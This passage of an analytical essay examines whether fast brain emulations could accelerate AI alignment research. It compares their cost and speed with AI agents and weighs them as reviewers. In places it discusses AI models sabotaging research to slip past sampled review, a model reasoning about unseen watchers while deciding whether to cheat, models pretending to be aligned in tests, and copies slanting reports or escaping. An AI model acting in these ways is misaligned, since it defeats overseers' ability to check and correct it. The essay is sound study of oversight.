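
OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its agents could now carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. By mid-August the agents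 ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor, but an hour of agent running time may accomplish more or less than an hour of human labor.

Success also varies widely by task. In the November figures, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time when writing the code that serves models to users.

OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40%, which would mean that 60% of the team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them. If output is proportional to headcount, agents would multiply output per person by about 1.7. The question was hypothetical and the researchers were guessing, but that gain is far below what one would expect from 41 or 750 tokens per second.

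The gap between fast output and modest gains is what one would expect if human judgement has become the slow part of the work. Suppose judgement takes 30% of a research project's time and only people can do it, while agents do everything else 20 times faster. The project's overall speed rises by

1 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 ÷ 20) ≈ 3 times.

Doing the rest infinitely fast would raise this only to 3.3. If emulated people did the judging at 5×, the figure would be

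1 ÷ (0.30 ÷ 5 + 0.70 ÷ 20) ≈ 10.5 times.

In the best case for premise 3, emulated people direct and review AI agents that do most of the work. This depends on people still being needed to judge the work when emulations exist. Completion rates for OpenAI's tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, so an estimate of what agents cannot do in late 2026 is a weak guide to the 2030s.

### Alignment research in particular

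There is little direct evidence on how well agents do alignment research. OpenAI hopes to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects it to be able to work on safety and alignment too, but its September report gives no separate success rate for alignment tasks. The November figures show that contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any research area OpenAI tracked. But OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July, and the measure tracks where people directed their effort, not what agents achieved.

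The other results suggest that agents could first take over the parts of alignment research whose answers are easy to check. An agent searching for ways around a monitoring system either finds one or doesn't, and Lean can check a proof about a simplified model of an AI system like any other proof. Large numbers of fast agents should be good at this work for the same reasons they were good at Navier–Stokes.

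The emulation proposals are meant for other questions, which have no such check. For example, researchers must use judgement to predict whether a training method will still work on a system much more capable than those tested so far, and a wrong answer may look convincing for years. Ten thousand agents could write ten thousand plausible arguments about it in an afternoon, but someone would still have to decide which to believe.

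## How much research progress extra thinking time buys

The proposals would give emulated people work such as deciding which of ten thousand plausible arguments to believe. Premise 4 is that they would make more progress on this work if they had longer to think. The evidence is indirect because nobody has run a researcher at five times normal speed. Most of it concerns the effect of adding researchers to a field rather than giving the same researchers more time.

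### One fast mind against many slow ones

Suppose a theorist tries a new definition of honesty for AI systems each month, and a counterexample to each one shows what the next must do. Twelve rounds take a year, or about ten weeks at 5× speed. No colleague can start on the seventh definition until someone has found a counterexample to the sixth.

Nobody knows how long such chains are in alignment research, so a rougher model is useful:

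progress per year = *s* × *N*^λ

Here *N* is the number of researchers, *s* is their speed factor, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as they duplicate more of one another's work. One living researcher working alone makes one unit of progress a year. If λ is 1, twice as many people make twice as much progress, and if λ is 0, extra people add nothing. At 0.5, progress grows as the square root of headcount, so doubling it takes four times as many people. Progress is proportional to speed, because a group in which everything runs twice as fast does the same work in half the time. This assumes that the things the group waits for speed up too, an assumption that will have to be dropped.

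With λ = 0.5, fifty emulations running at 5× human speed produce 5 × √50 ≈ 35 units of progress a year. 250 living people would put in the same number of researcher-years but produce only √250 ≈ 16 units. In general, running researchers *s* times faster produces *s*^(1−λ) times as much progress as getting the same number of researcher-hours from extra people. With λ = 0.5, that is 2.2 times as much at 5×, 10 times at 100× and 100 times at 10,000×.

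Matching the fifty emulations at 5× would take 1,250 living researchers, who would cost $500 million a year at $200 an hour, compared with $17.5 billion for the emulations. The number of living researchers needed rises with the square of the speed, so if emulation costs stay proportional to speed, the two costs would be equal at about 175×. At 100×, the emulations would still cost more, but the project would need 500,000 living researchers to match them, and no amount of money would produce that many good ones. The case for buying speed is therefore weak at 5× and much better at 100×.

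Emulations compare less favorably with machine-learning systems. If 2,000 AI instances each did a researcher's work at 5×, they would make 5 × √2,000 ≈ 224 units a year, more than six times as much as the fifty emulations. They would also need far less hardware, since 2,000 instances of a current model fit on roughly the 20,000 chips that one emulation needs. That one emulation would make 5 units a year.

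| λ | 50 emulations at 5× | 250 living researchers | 2,000 AI instances at 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 94 | 63 | 1,495 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 16 | 224 |
| 0.25 | 13 | 4 | 33 |

A low λ narrows the gap but never closes it, so the result depends mainly on whether an AI instance's work is as good as a person's. At λ = 0.5, the 2,000 instances stay ahead as long as each does at least 80% of what a living researcher does in the same time. However, λ may differ between the two groups, because 2,000 copies of one AI model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, while fifty scanned researchers would differ from one another. If λ were 0.25 for the AI instances and 0.5 for the people, the two groups would make about equal progress, at 33 for the instances and 35 for the people.

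The model also gives the best way to divide a fixed number of chips among emulations. If the chips an emulation needs were exactly proportional to its speed, a project should run one emulation as fast as possible before starting a second. On real hardware, the number of chips needed rises steeply near the speed ceiling *s*max. Combining the model with the earlier formula for chips per emulation gives a best speed of (1 − λ) × *s*max. For H100s, with a ceiling of 10× and λ = 0.5, that is 5×. A million H100s could run 11 emulations at 5×, making about 17 units of progress a year, or 50 at 1.8×, making about 13.

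### How much researchers duplicate one another

The exponent λ comes from the economics of growth. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is how advanced the technology is, *E* is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the field advances. If effort stays constant, the equation implies that *A* eventually grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1/β. With β = 2, a hundred times as much time makes the technology only ten times more advanced. So even a single mind that never duplicates work gets diminishing returns from extra thinking time.

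*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of how economists measure these exponents, describes a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs, which economists call "stepping on toes". The studies behind such estimates typically measure inputs by spending or headcount and outputs by patents or productivity, so they provide little evidence about a small theoretical field with no patents.

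Newer work on AI mostly estimates a different number, the overall return to research, which is λ ÷ β in Jones's equation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that, under steady growth, this return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses the same ratio, since AI research that feeds back into itself accelerates only if the ratio is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and their ranges include values above and below 1.

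The return to speed depends on 1/β, so even a precise value for the ratio would not determine it. If the ratio is 1, λ and β could both be 0.3, which makes 1/β about 3.3, or both be 0.9, which makes it about 1.1.

People who model AI progress tend to pick a plausible value for λ, such as 0.7, or 0.4 when they want to be pessimistic. At 0.7, the 2,000 AI instances make 13 times as much progress as the fifty emulations, and at 0.4 they make a little over four times as much.

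*AgentRxiv* (2025) compared three automated laboratories running in parallel, each producing 40 papers and able to read the others' results, with a single laboratory that produced 40 papers in sequence. The three reached higher accuracy sooner, but together they cost $280 instead of $92, and some of the extra money was spent testing similar ideas before any laboratory could learn from the others.

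Some at MIRI think λ is close to zero for the people who matter most in alignment. In their experience, a strong new researcher opens a new direction instead of speeding up an existing one, because the field is so open that people have to rely on intuition, and few share the same intuitions. Assistants might double a leading researcher's pace. But if each direction takes 30 years to pay off, adding a hundred more leading researchers would not shorten that time. Running the researchers at 5× speed would cut it to six years, and running them at 100× would cut it to under four months.

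Some research directions surely take longer than others, so extra people must help a little. Suppose directions take 30 years on average, with a standard deviation of five. The shortest of 50 would then take about 19 years, and the shortest of 2,000 about 13. Having forty times as many people therefore shortens the wait by about a third, while a fivefold speedup shortens it by four fifths. The example uses invented numbers and assumes that somebody can tell which direction has succeeded.

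An academic who replied to the MIRI argument thought a new field usually needs 30 to 40 years to mature, because a younger generation has to grow up and criticise the founders. Fifty emulations running at 5× speed would experience 35 years in seven calendar years, but they would still be the same fifty people, with no younger generation to criticise them unless the project also scanned younger researchers.

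The value of λ can also rise. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that technology determines how well research inputs can work in parallel. The essay's LessWrong version gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, software that coordinates many AI agents so that one project can use more computing at once. The essay argues that a shortage of research inputs has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to combine them, but that this could change if automation made the inputs grow very fast. Better coordination would help large numbers of AI instances much more than it would help fifty emulations.

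### Work that keeps its own pace

So far the model has let everything speed up with the researcher. In practice, training runs, laboratory work and messages to people outside go at their own pace. Amdahl's law, which the engineer Gene Amdahl devised for parallel computers, gives the effect. If a share *f* of a project's time is externally paced, running the researchers at speed *s* makes the whole project faster by

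gain = 1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s*)

| Externally paced share *f* | Gain at 5× | Gain at 100× | Gain at 10,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 | 50 | 99 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 9.2 | 9.99 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If 10% of research work can't be sped up (*f* = 10%), an emulation running at 5× keeps most of its speed advantage. Increasing its speed from 100× to 10,000× makes research only 9% faster, regardless of hardware cost.

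For mathematical alignment theory, *f* should be small, because a theorist mostly needs a notebook, the literature and a computer to check proofs. Even so, small delays matter at high speeds. If a living theorist spends one minute of an eight-hour day waiting for a computer, the gain would be 4.96 at 5× and 83 at 100×, but only 458 at 10,000×. An emulation at that last speed would experience a one-second tool response as a wait of nearly three hours, and an hour-long computation as a wait of more than a year. Yudkowsky's fifty researchers would need either tools that had sped up as much as they had or work that hardly used tools.

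If a project alternates a week of analysis with a week of training an AI model, *f* is 50%, and faster thinking can at most double the project's pace. Researchers can do other work during some waits, so only waits that delay the longest chain of dependent steps count towards *f*. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of *f* for experiments on AI models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI companies should publish what they spend on computing for experiments, by area and over time, because this would help show how much a shortage of computing holds back automated research.

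More chips can shorten some experiments and let others run in parallel. But fifty emulations running at 5× human speed would want results five times as often as fifty living researchers, and the million chips they run on would not be available for experiments.

Amdahl's law is also pessimistic because it assumes thinking can't replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models research effort with a more flexible function of computing and thinking, and applies λ to the result. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other, and Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of one half. At an elasticity of 1, the gain with *f* = 10% is *s*^0.9. A researcher with years to spare might design a small experiment that answers the same question as a large one, or get more out of old data, which would raise the elasticity.

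At 5× speed, the two formulas give research speedups of 3.6× and 4.3×, so the choice between them hardly matters. At 10,000×, they give 10× and about 4,000×. We can't estimate how much a very fast emulation would speed up experimental research without knowing how well thinking can replace experiments.

Checking the work can also be a bottleneck. *Could we automate AI alignment research?* applies Amdahl's law to a hope associated with OpenAI's Superalignment project, that an automated researcher might do a thousand years of work in a week. That would be a 52,000× speedup, so AI would have to do about 99.998% of the work. If a paper takes 100 hours to write and a person needs one hour to check it, even instant writing would speed up research only about 100×, to about two years of research a week. An emulated checker running at 5× human speed would raise that limit to 500×. The same emulation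 writing papers unaided would give only a 5× speedup, so it would help much more by checking.

### Hanson on diminishing returns

Hanson expects much faster emulations than anyone else discussed here, but he is doubtful about how much they would speed up research. In a blog post written around the time of *The Age of Em*, he answered critics who thought that ordinary AI would overtake emulations within hours. The critics imagined a million emulated AI researchers, each a hundred times better than average and running a million times faster than a human. The field then had about a thousand researchers of average quality, so in this scenario progress would be a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

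Hanson objected that running an emulation a million times faster costs at least a million times as much. A team of a million such emulations would cost at least as much to run as a trillion at human speed, and the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford it. Faster emulations would also speed up most other fields, so AI research would not advance much faster than the rest. A star researcher's record exaggerates what copies of that person would achieve on new problems, since some of their past success was luck.

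Hanson's main argument is that research has diminishing returns. He wrote that measured progress grows more like the square root of the number of researchers than in proportion to it, and that most useful innovation comes from outside formal research. If returns were anywhere near proportional, countries that spend more on research should grow noticeably faster, and he saw little sign of that. He concluded that doubling the number of AI researchers, "or doubling their speed", would come nowhere near doubling useful innovation.

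The evidence for the square root concerns headcount, and Hanson applies it to speed without further argument. Several things could cause diminishing returns, and not all of them affect a faster researcher. Two people can unknowingly do the same experiment, whereas one person with twice as much time normally remembers having done it. But ideas get harder to find however the work is organized, and if most innovation comes from using things in practice, fast thinkers in a data center will miss much of it. The table gives the progress of fifty emulations with λ = 0.5 under three assumptions: speed counts in full, speed counts like extra people, and speed counts in full but 10% of the work is externally paced.

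| Speed | Speed counts in full | Speed counts like headcount | Speed in full, *f* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 35 | 16 | 25 |
| 100× | 707 | 71 | 65 |
| 10,000× | 70,700 | 707 | 71 |

Hanson's way of counting underestimates progress at 5×. If a tenth of the work has to wait for the outside world, his estimate is about right at 100×, though for a different reason, and ten times too high at 10,000×. Under that assumption, 2,000 AI instances at 5× would produce about 160 units a year, more than twice as much as fifty people at 10,000×. If only 1% of the work had to wait, the fifty people would produce about 700 units a year and the AI instances about 215.

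Hanson thought external pacing was a modest problem because fields that depend only partly on physical processes could spend more money to make up for the delay. This assumes that research inputs can replace one another fairly easily.

In the same post, Hanson made a forecast that has fared badly. He estimated that at past rates of progress, ordinary AI would take two to four centuries to reach human ability in a typical subfield, and that emulations would be ready sooner. If emulations arrived halfway through that period, the economy would still double about ten times before ordinary AI reached that level. Those doublings might take only ten months, but fast emulations would experience at least ten subjective centuries in that time.

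Hanson had extrapolated from decades of slow progress and discounted the impressive demonstrations of the time as more of the same. About a decade later, OpenAI's agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a computer-checked proof and can complete nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, while nobody has produced a faithful emulation of a worm.

The argument about returns could still be right despite this error. AI has improved quickly, but spending on researchers and computers has risen enormously, so each extra dollar may have bought less than the one before. The error does count against Hanson's further conclusion that nobody can expect huge gains from a huge new investment in one field.

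### Whether a century would be enough

Even if extra thinking time greatly increases research progress, it may not be enough to solve alignment. Readers of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* disagreed about whether a community of researchers with ordinary human abilities could solve it in a hundred years. One thought they probably could, if the problem is solvable at all. Yudkowsky guessed that they would settle on "a plausible-sounding non-solution" that would kill everyone at the end of the hundred years. He wrote that faster researchers would not be enough, though he expected that people could also make uploads more capable.

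Yudkowsky seems to have become more pessimistic about what extra research time could achieve. In 2015 he proposed fast uploads as a possible pivotal act. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he still wrote that he wasn't calling any of the difficulties impossible for human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. A reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quoted a later remark in which he said he no longer believed present civilization would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work, and that it would need to augment human intelligence first.

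The difference between the *AGI Ruin* statement and his guess about the uploads is the retries. Over a century of ordinary science, people learn from bridges that fall down and drugs that fail in trials. Running researchers faster gives them more years of thought but no extra attempts at building a superintelligence and surviving the mistakes. Emulated researchers could test their methods on weaker systems, but only as fast as those systems can be trained. One of the questions they would be trying to answer is whether the lessons carry over to much stronger systems.

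Other readers asked who would be in this community, and whether it would help to choose only the best tenth of researchers or to run many copies of Yudkowsky. An emulation project can select people more carefully than a whole field can, because it needs only a few. But copies of one person would be especially likely to accept the same wrong answer. One reader also asked whether Yudkowsky was assuming that somebody would definitely build AGI when the hundred years ran out. If the researchers could report that they had no solution yet, and others would wait, a plausible mistake would be less dangerous because critics would have more time to find it.

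History supports the optimists to the extent that alignment resembles mathematics, where a false proof seldom survives a century of attention. Philosophy is a less encouraging comparison, because able people have worked on some of its questions for much longer without agreeing on the answers. The only estimates available are guesses. One LessWrong user put the chance of success at perhaps 25%, given a hundred years and a free hand to build up the field slowly.

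*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* is more hopeful. It compares problems by the person-years they took, judges AI safety to be harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo program, and guesses that 10 to 20% of the work is done. The remaining work would then be four to nine times what people have done so far. If they had done 5,000 researcher-years of work, a round number chosen for illustration, 20,000 to 45,000 would remain. With no duplication and no waiting, fifty emulations would finish it in 80 to 180 years at 5×, four to nine years at 100×, and less than five weeks at 10,000×.

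*Can we safely automate alignment research?* says that AI researchers at the level of top human experts would let a project do at least as well as it could with human labor alone, but much faster. Emulated people are meant to offer the same benefit. But if Yudkowsky is right that unenhanced researchers would fail, running them at 100× would mean they fail after a year instead of a century.

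## Whether human motives compensate for lower speed

An emulated researcher running at 5× costs far more per hour of thought than a living one, and its chips could instead run about 2,000 instances of a language model. A project might still want the emulation if it could trust the emulation's motives but couldn't be sure of the models'. This is premise 5, and most of the case for using a slower, more expensive researcher depends on it.

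The argument is clearest in the LessWrong post *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. Its author asks whether anyone can create an agent more capable than themselves that reliably wants the same things. Scanning a person and running the copy faster would achieve this, at least for some people. The copy would begin with the person's memories, attachments and ambitions, and extra speed would not by itself replace them. The author calls this an existence proof, a single example showing that such alignment is possible, and suspects it is essentially the only one.

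The post defines two degrees to which an emulation's motives could match its original's. Under *weak upload sufficiency*, a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. It would want her to go on living, and would protect her if it became the most powerful agent in the world. The author is confident of this. Under *strong upload sufficiency*, an emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original. It could act purely on the wishes she had before the scan, giving its own welfare no special weight. The author thinks this is roughly true of some people but not all.

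Both definitions concern a copy's loyalty to one person, which is the only kind of alignment the author advocates, but an alignment project needs the copy to be honest with everybody else. Weak sufficiency is not enough, because an emulation could be fond of its original and still slant its reports to keep itself running. Strong sufficiency would produce a copy that serves the original faithfully, but such a copy is only as good as the original's intentions. The project therefore needs an honest researcher and a copy that works as honestly as that researcher would have.

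The person whose brain was scanned would probably be dead, because current methods cut the brain into slices to scan it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* lists this among the practical objections. It also predicts that an emulation would drift from the original person unless it kept studying her, which would be impossible after a destructive scan. The project couldn't ask the person and the emulation the same question and compare their answers, either.

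### Errors in the copy

The argument depends on an accurate copy, and the features that matter most for character may be the hardest to copy accurately. How neurons respond from one millisecond to the next seems fairly robust, according to the 2026 memo, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. The rules by which neurons change over hours and days seem more delicate. Common antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepine sedatives impair memory formation, and changing one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects cognitive style. An emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably still talk sensibly, but its learning, emotional control and personality would change, as a person's might after long exposure to a drug. The memo's author thinks it quite possible that uploading would produce someone who is "effectively drunk or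 insane".

Many people take antidepressants for years and their colleagues still trust them, so the drug examples are less worrying than they seem. But a drug acts on a brain whose other chemistry is intact and can adjust. Errors in an emulation's rules could push it into states that no living brain can reach, and nobody has seen how people behave in those states.

A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* pointed out that people know roughly how human minds work and can recognize when something is seriously wrong. Observers should therefore notice a confused or delusional emulation quickly, but they would take much longer to notice one that had become slightly less scrupulous or was growing suspicious of its colleagues. Low speed makes this problem worse, because observing an emulation through ten subjective years takes about five weeks at 100× and two years at 5×.

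The uploading post proposes a method that might avoid scanning altogether. A new neural network would be trained from scratch to predict what a person will do, using recordings of that person's brain activity. The recordings would become more and more out of date as training went on, so the network would have to predict the person's choices instead of reading them off. The person would survive, but the network might not work the way the person does. Yudkowsky objects that such a network is like an alien actress, who must be smarter than you to predict what you will do and may have aims of her own. The post accepts that ordinary imitation training has this problem, but suggests that enough brain data might make prediction so easy that the simplest solution is to simulate the person. Unless that works, the argument from inherited motives applies only to emulations in the strict sense.

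### A researcher who cannot learn

Davidad expects that an otherwise accurate copy might be unable to form memories. He says Yudkowsky thinks this would make uploads useless for reducing the risk from AI. Davidad had no strong view on that, and his readers argued about how much a mind that cannot form memories could do.

One reader imagined scanning a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad on the way into the exam and running the emulation with its synapses fixed. The reader guessed that it would do about as well as the living student, since a medalist had once described solving problems as concentrating very hard until the answer appeared. Another reader replied that the student had done most of the learning in the months before the exam. A frozen emulation of the physicist Edward Witten would know far more string theory than GPT-4, the leading model at the time, but could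 not write groundbreaking new papers as Witten does.

Language models have since weakened that reply. A model's parameters do not change while it works either, yet groups of agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem by writing down partial results and passing them on. A frozen emulation could keep notes too. Davidad thought short-term thinking would be enough if people can split hard thinking into short pieces and give each to someone who sees only a small part of the problem. He was very unsure that this hypothesis, called factored cognition, is true.

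The Navier–Stokes result supports the hypothesis for mathematics, but a frozen person would struggle much more than a model. A current model can use hundreds of pages at once. Someone whose memories fade after ten minutes can read only about 2,400 words before starting again, including notes from earlier sessions. They might be able to check one step of an argument in that time, but they would not be able to understand a new field.

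Adding the missing learning rules may also require a more detailed scan. One reader noted that the worm *C. elegans* stores some of what it learns in chemical circuits inside single neurons. Resetting the temperature it avoids requires new proteins and takes hours. A scan that recorded only synapses and electrical properties would miss these circuits.

### Isolation and drift

Learning can change an emulation's motives. The post's author thinks a project could destroy the alignment between copy and original by running the copy 10,000 times faster than everything else until it went insane, but expects any competent project to avoid this. Yudkowsky's example uses the same speed, though his fifty researchers would have each other for company. The table shows how isolated from living people they would be. The last column assumes that the emulation slows down to real time for a one-hour meeting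 every clock day.

| Speed | One minute of a living person's speech lasts | An eight-hour wait for a reply lasts | Subjective time between daily meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 5 minutes | 40 hours | 5 days |
| 100× | 1 hour 40 minutes | 33 days | 3 months |
| 10,000× | 7 days | 9 years | 26 years |

At 5×, the emulation has roughly a weekly meeting with the outside world, much like a researcher at a remote field station. It would need to slow down for these conversations, because a quarter-second pause would otherwise feel longer than a second. Emma Templeton and colleagues at Dartmouth had 66 strangers hold ten conversations each and found that the faster people respond to each other, the more connected they feel. The study did not test people thinking at different speeds, but it suggests that even a modest mismatch would make them feel less connected.

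In *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson expects emulations that often talk to humans to run near human speed. The slower of two emulations can move to faster hardware for a conversation, but a living colleague cannot. An emulation running at 10,000× that slowed down for an hour's meeting would give up more than a year of subjective time, so it would be tempted to skip the meeting.

Isolation could damage the work as well as the person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers who work in secret probably won't understand enough to solve alignment, because the problem is too hard for a small group alone. The same argument applies to fifty people who hear from outsiders once in 26 years, even if their work isn't secret.

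People change even in good company. A reader of the uploading post said that their values had shifted in ten years and that their future self might horrify them after several centuries. The author replied that people usually endorse the way their values have changed and feel protective towards their younger selves. The reader attributed most of that endorsement to people judging by their current values. No one has lived for several centuries, so observation can't settle the matter. The author concedes that strong upload sufficiency would probably decay into the weak kind over time, and perhaps into something worse.

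An emulated person who thinks for a century has as much time to drift at 5× as at 100×. The advantage of 5× is that the century takes 20 calendar years, so colleagues have about a thousand weekly meetings in which to notice a change. A project with only two years available would run each person for ten subjective years at 5×, and most people have seen colleagues change over a decade.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed a way to stop drift at any speed. Copies would agree to be deleted after a limited time, and a fresh copy from the same saved state would take over. Some people might accept this. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers in which more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives the destruction of their body if an identical one appears elsewhere. But the survey did not ask about deleting one copy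 while others carry on. Resetting also erases what the copy has learned. In a term of one subjective year, which is 73 days on the clock at 5×, a copy could learn a subject and write up its results, but each successor would have to learn the subject again.

### Whether the people deserve the trust

An accurate emulation of an untrustworthy person would also be untrustworthy. One reader of the uploading post described meeting a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and thought a powerful AI with such a person's values would be as dangerous as any other. The post's author would emulate a fairly large number of people, more than ten, and rely on the decent majority to restrain the rest, as societies do now. Each person would need a separate scan, since copies of one researcher would be poor judges of one another.

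The pool of candidates may be small. In the davidad discussion, the reader jbash argued that anyone who volunteers to die for an imperfect emulation is deeply atypical and possibly a dangerous fanatic. Others mentioned astronauts, the climbers who died on Nanga Parbat before anyone reached the top, and people with a terminal illness, who would have at least one quite ordinary motive for accepting. But volunteers would also need to be good at alignment research, and few people would be both willing and qualified.

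A researcher builds a record of honesty among colleagues of about the same speed and power. The 2026 memo expresses doubt that even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in circumstances as strange as an emulation's. Speed would be part of the strangeness. Hanson expects faster minds to out-think slower ones, win arguments against them and be harder for them to read. At 10,000×, an emulation has nearly three hours to prepare an answer for every second its overseer waits. At 5× it has five seconds, and overseers can compensate by taking longer, working in pairs or using AI tools.

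An emulation's motives also depend on how the project treats it. The post's author admits that an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take over the life of the person it was copied from, and that torture could probably turn almost any emulation against that person. If emulations at 5× fall behind AI systems, their owners may be tempted to alter the simulated brains to make them more productive. Shulman warned that competition could force people to adopt such changes even at the risk of insanity or changed values. If small chemical changes can alter a personality, there would be little reason to trust an emulation altered enough to compete with AI.

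### Emulations as reviewers

Emulated people might be more useful judging AI systems' research than doing their own. Suppose 2,000 instances of a model each write a page in the time a living person takes to read one. A reviewer at 5× reads five pages in that time, so

share of pages read = 5 ÷ 2,000 = 1 in 400.

The table's estimates are generous because they ignore sleep, for both living and emulated reviewers, and the instances keep writing while the reviewer sleeps. A reviewer who works 2,000 hours in each subjective year would see about 1 page in 1,750.

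| Reviewers | Share of pages read |
|---|---|
| One living person | 1 in 2,000 |
| One emulation at 5× | 1 in 400 |
| One emulation at 100× | 1 in 20 |
| 50 emulations at 5×, or 250 living people | 1 in 8 |
| 400 emulations at 5×, or 2,000 living people | All |

Emulations running at 5× would need at least 8 million H100s to read everything, 400 times as many as the 2,000 instances use. No project would use that many, so reviewers have to choose what to read.

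Reviewers could read a random sample. A reviewer running at 5× human speed and reading 240 words per subjective minute would get through 1,000 pages of 300 words in just over four clock hours. If none of those pages is faulty, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all the pages are, whatever the total. But the instances write 400,000 pages in those four hours, so as many as 1,200 faulty ones could remain. If only ten of the 400,000 contained deliberate sabotage, the chance that the sample included even one would be about 2.5%. Sampling is therefore better at catching a model that is often careless than one that cheats rarely. These figures also assume that the reviewer recognizes every faulty page they read.

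AI assistance could greatly improve the reviewer's odds of catching sabotage. Suppose another AI system picks out the most suspicious 1 page in 400, and its selection contains 90% of the sabotaged pages. The reviewer's chance of seeing any given sabotaged page then rises from 0.25% to 90%. However, the reviewer would have difficulty confirming the 90% figure. A filter built from the same model might have the same faults, or might deliberately let sabotage through. The reviewer could spend a fifth of the time on random pages that the filter had passed, but this would be a weak test because it would cover so few of them.

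AI assistance would help living reviewers as much as emulated ones. According to the 2026 memo, adding expensive emulations to oversight bodies would bring little gain when living people with AI tools are available. That seems right for most reviewing, since living reviewers can read as much as emulations can for a small fraction of the cost.

Emulated reviewers would have an advantage when reviews must be done in sequence. Suppose an AI project needs 50 such approvals, each taking eight hours of thought. One living reviewer would take ten working weeks. Living reviewers working in shifts around the clock would take 17 days and lose some understanding at each handover. Fresh copies of an emulated reviewer running at 5× human speed would take just over three days. A developer under pressure is more likely to wait three days than ten weeks.

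A project could also use saved copies to test how much a reviewer's judgement depends on the source of the work. It could give the same document to two fresh copies of the reviewer and tell only one that it came from a trusted colleague, which it could not do with a living reviewer.

Rival states might let such reviewers into each other's secret projects. In Shulman's scheme for enforcing treaties, inspection teams include copies from each side, send out only short public messages and regularly return to their saved state, so they cannot take secrets home. Since forgetting is an advantage in this job, a frozen emulation might be able to do it if each inspection were brief.

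### Inspecting models and inspecting people

All these uses assume that emulated people are more trustworthy than the systems they review. The memo's author questions this because researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing models by the time emulations exist.

An emulation is also software. Shulman proposed testing copies exhaustively to determine their loyalties, both by putting them in staged situations and by observing their software directly. In principle, researchers could read the voltage of every simulated neuron, just as they can read every number in a language model. But being able to read these values isn't the same as understanding them in either case, as the long effort to simulate the worm C. elegans has shown.

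The memo's argument about the cost of testing is stronger. Putting an emulation through 1,000 staged situations lasting ten subjective minutes each would cost $1.3 million at $8,000 per subjective hour. Putting a language model through the same situations, with 20,000 tokens written in each, would cost $200 to $600 in total at the memo's price of $10 to $30 per million tokens. Each test of whether an emulation's character holds up over a subjective year would cost about $70 million.

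The tests also raise an ethical problem. If the emulation is conscious, staging a situation deceives a person, and deleting the copy afterwards may kill that person. Doing this thousands of times would be a serious wrong, and it would give the surviving copies a human reason to turn against the project.

Evidence about testing AI systems is mixed. Models that reason in words leave a record that researchers can read, and no one can get such a record from a living person. In 2025, OpenAI published some of the reasoning of a model deciding whether to cheat on a task. It mentioned possible watchers who "cannot see internal reasoning; but they can still run analysis". The reasoning revealed what the model was considering, but much of it was repetitive jargon with no clear meaning. It also showed that a model can take possible observers into account, and such a model may behave better in tests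 than elsewhere.

Carlsmith discusses this gap between tests and real use in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, noting that a model's good behavior has to carry over from safe situations to dangerous ones "on the first safety-critical try". *Giving AIs safe motivations* argues that this would be much easier to ensure if the model followed instructions in safe situations and researchers had ruled out that it was merely pretending to be aligned. Carlsmith thinks the available ways of ruling this out could easily fail. If one worked, the model would not be trying to hide how its behavior might change in dangerous situations, and researchers could study similar changes between safe situations. Carlsmith leaves open how much more they would need to understand about the model's internal workings.

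An emulated person would also be facing their situation for the first time, since nobody has ever lived as a fast copy with influence over the future of AI. But other people could predict an emulated person's behavior better than an AI's. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts that the less human-like an AI's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply in a given case, though he takes some comfort from how well current systems already behave in new situations. Predictability is the best remaining argument for trusting an emulated reviewer over an AI system, but living reviewers are predictable too, without any doubt about whether they are accurate copies.

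## Whether fast emulations could arrive in time

Even a perfectly trustworthy emulation helps only if it is running before AI developers make the decisions it is meant to improve (premise 6). On present forecasts, emulations would arrive about a decade too late, unless AI itself builds them or governments hold AI development back.

### Forecasts for emulation

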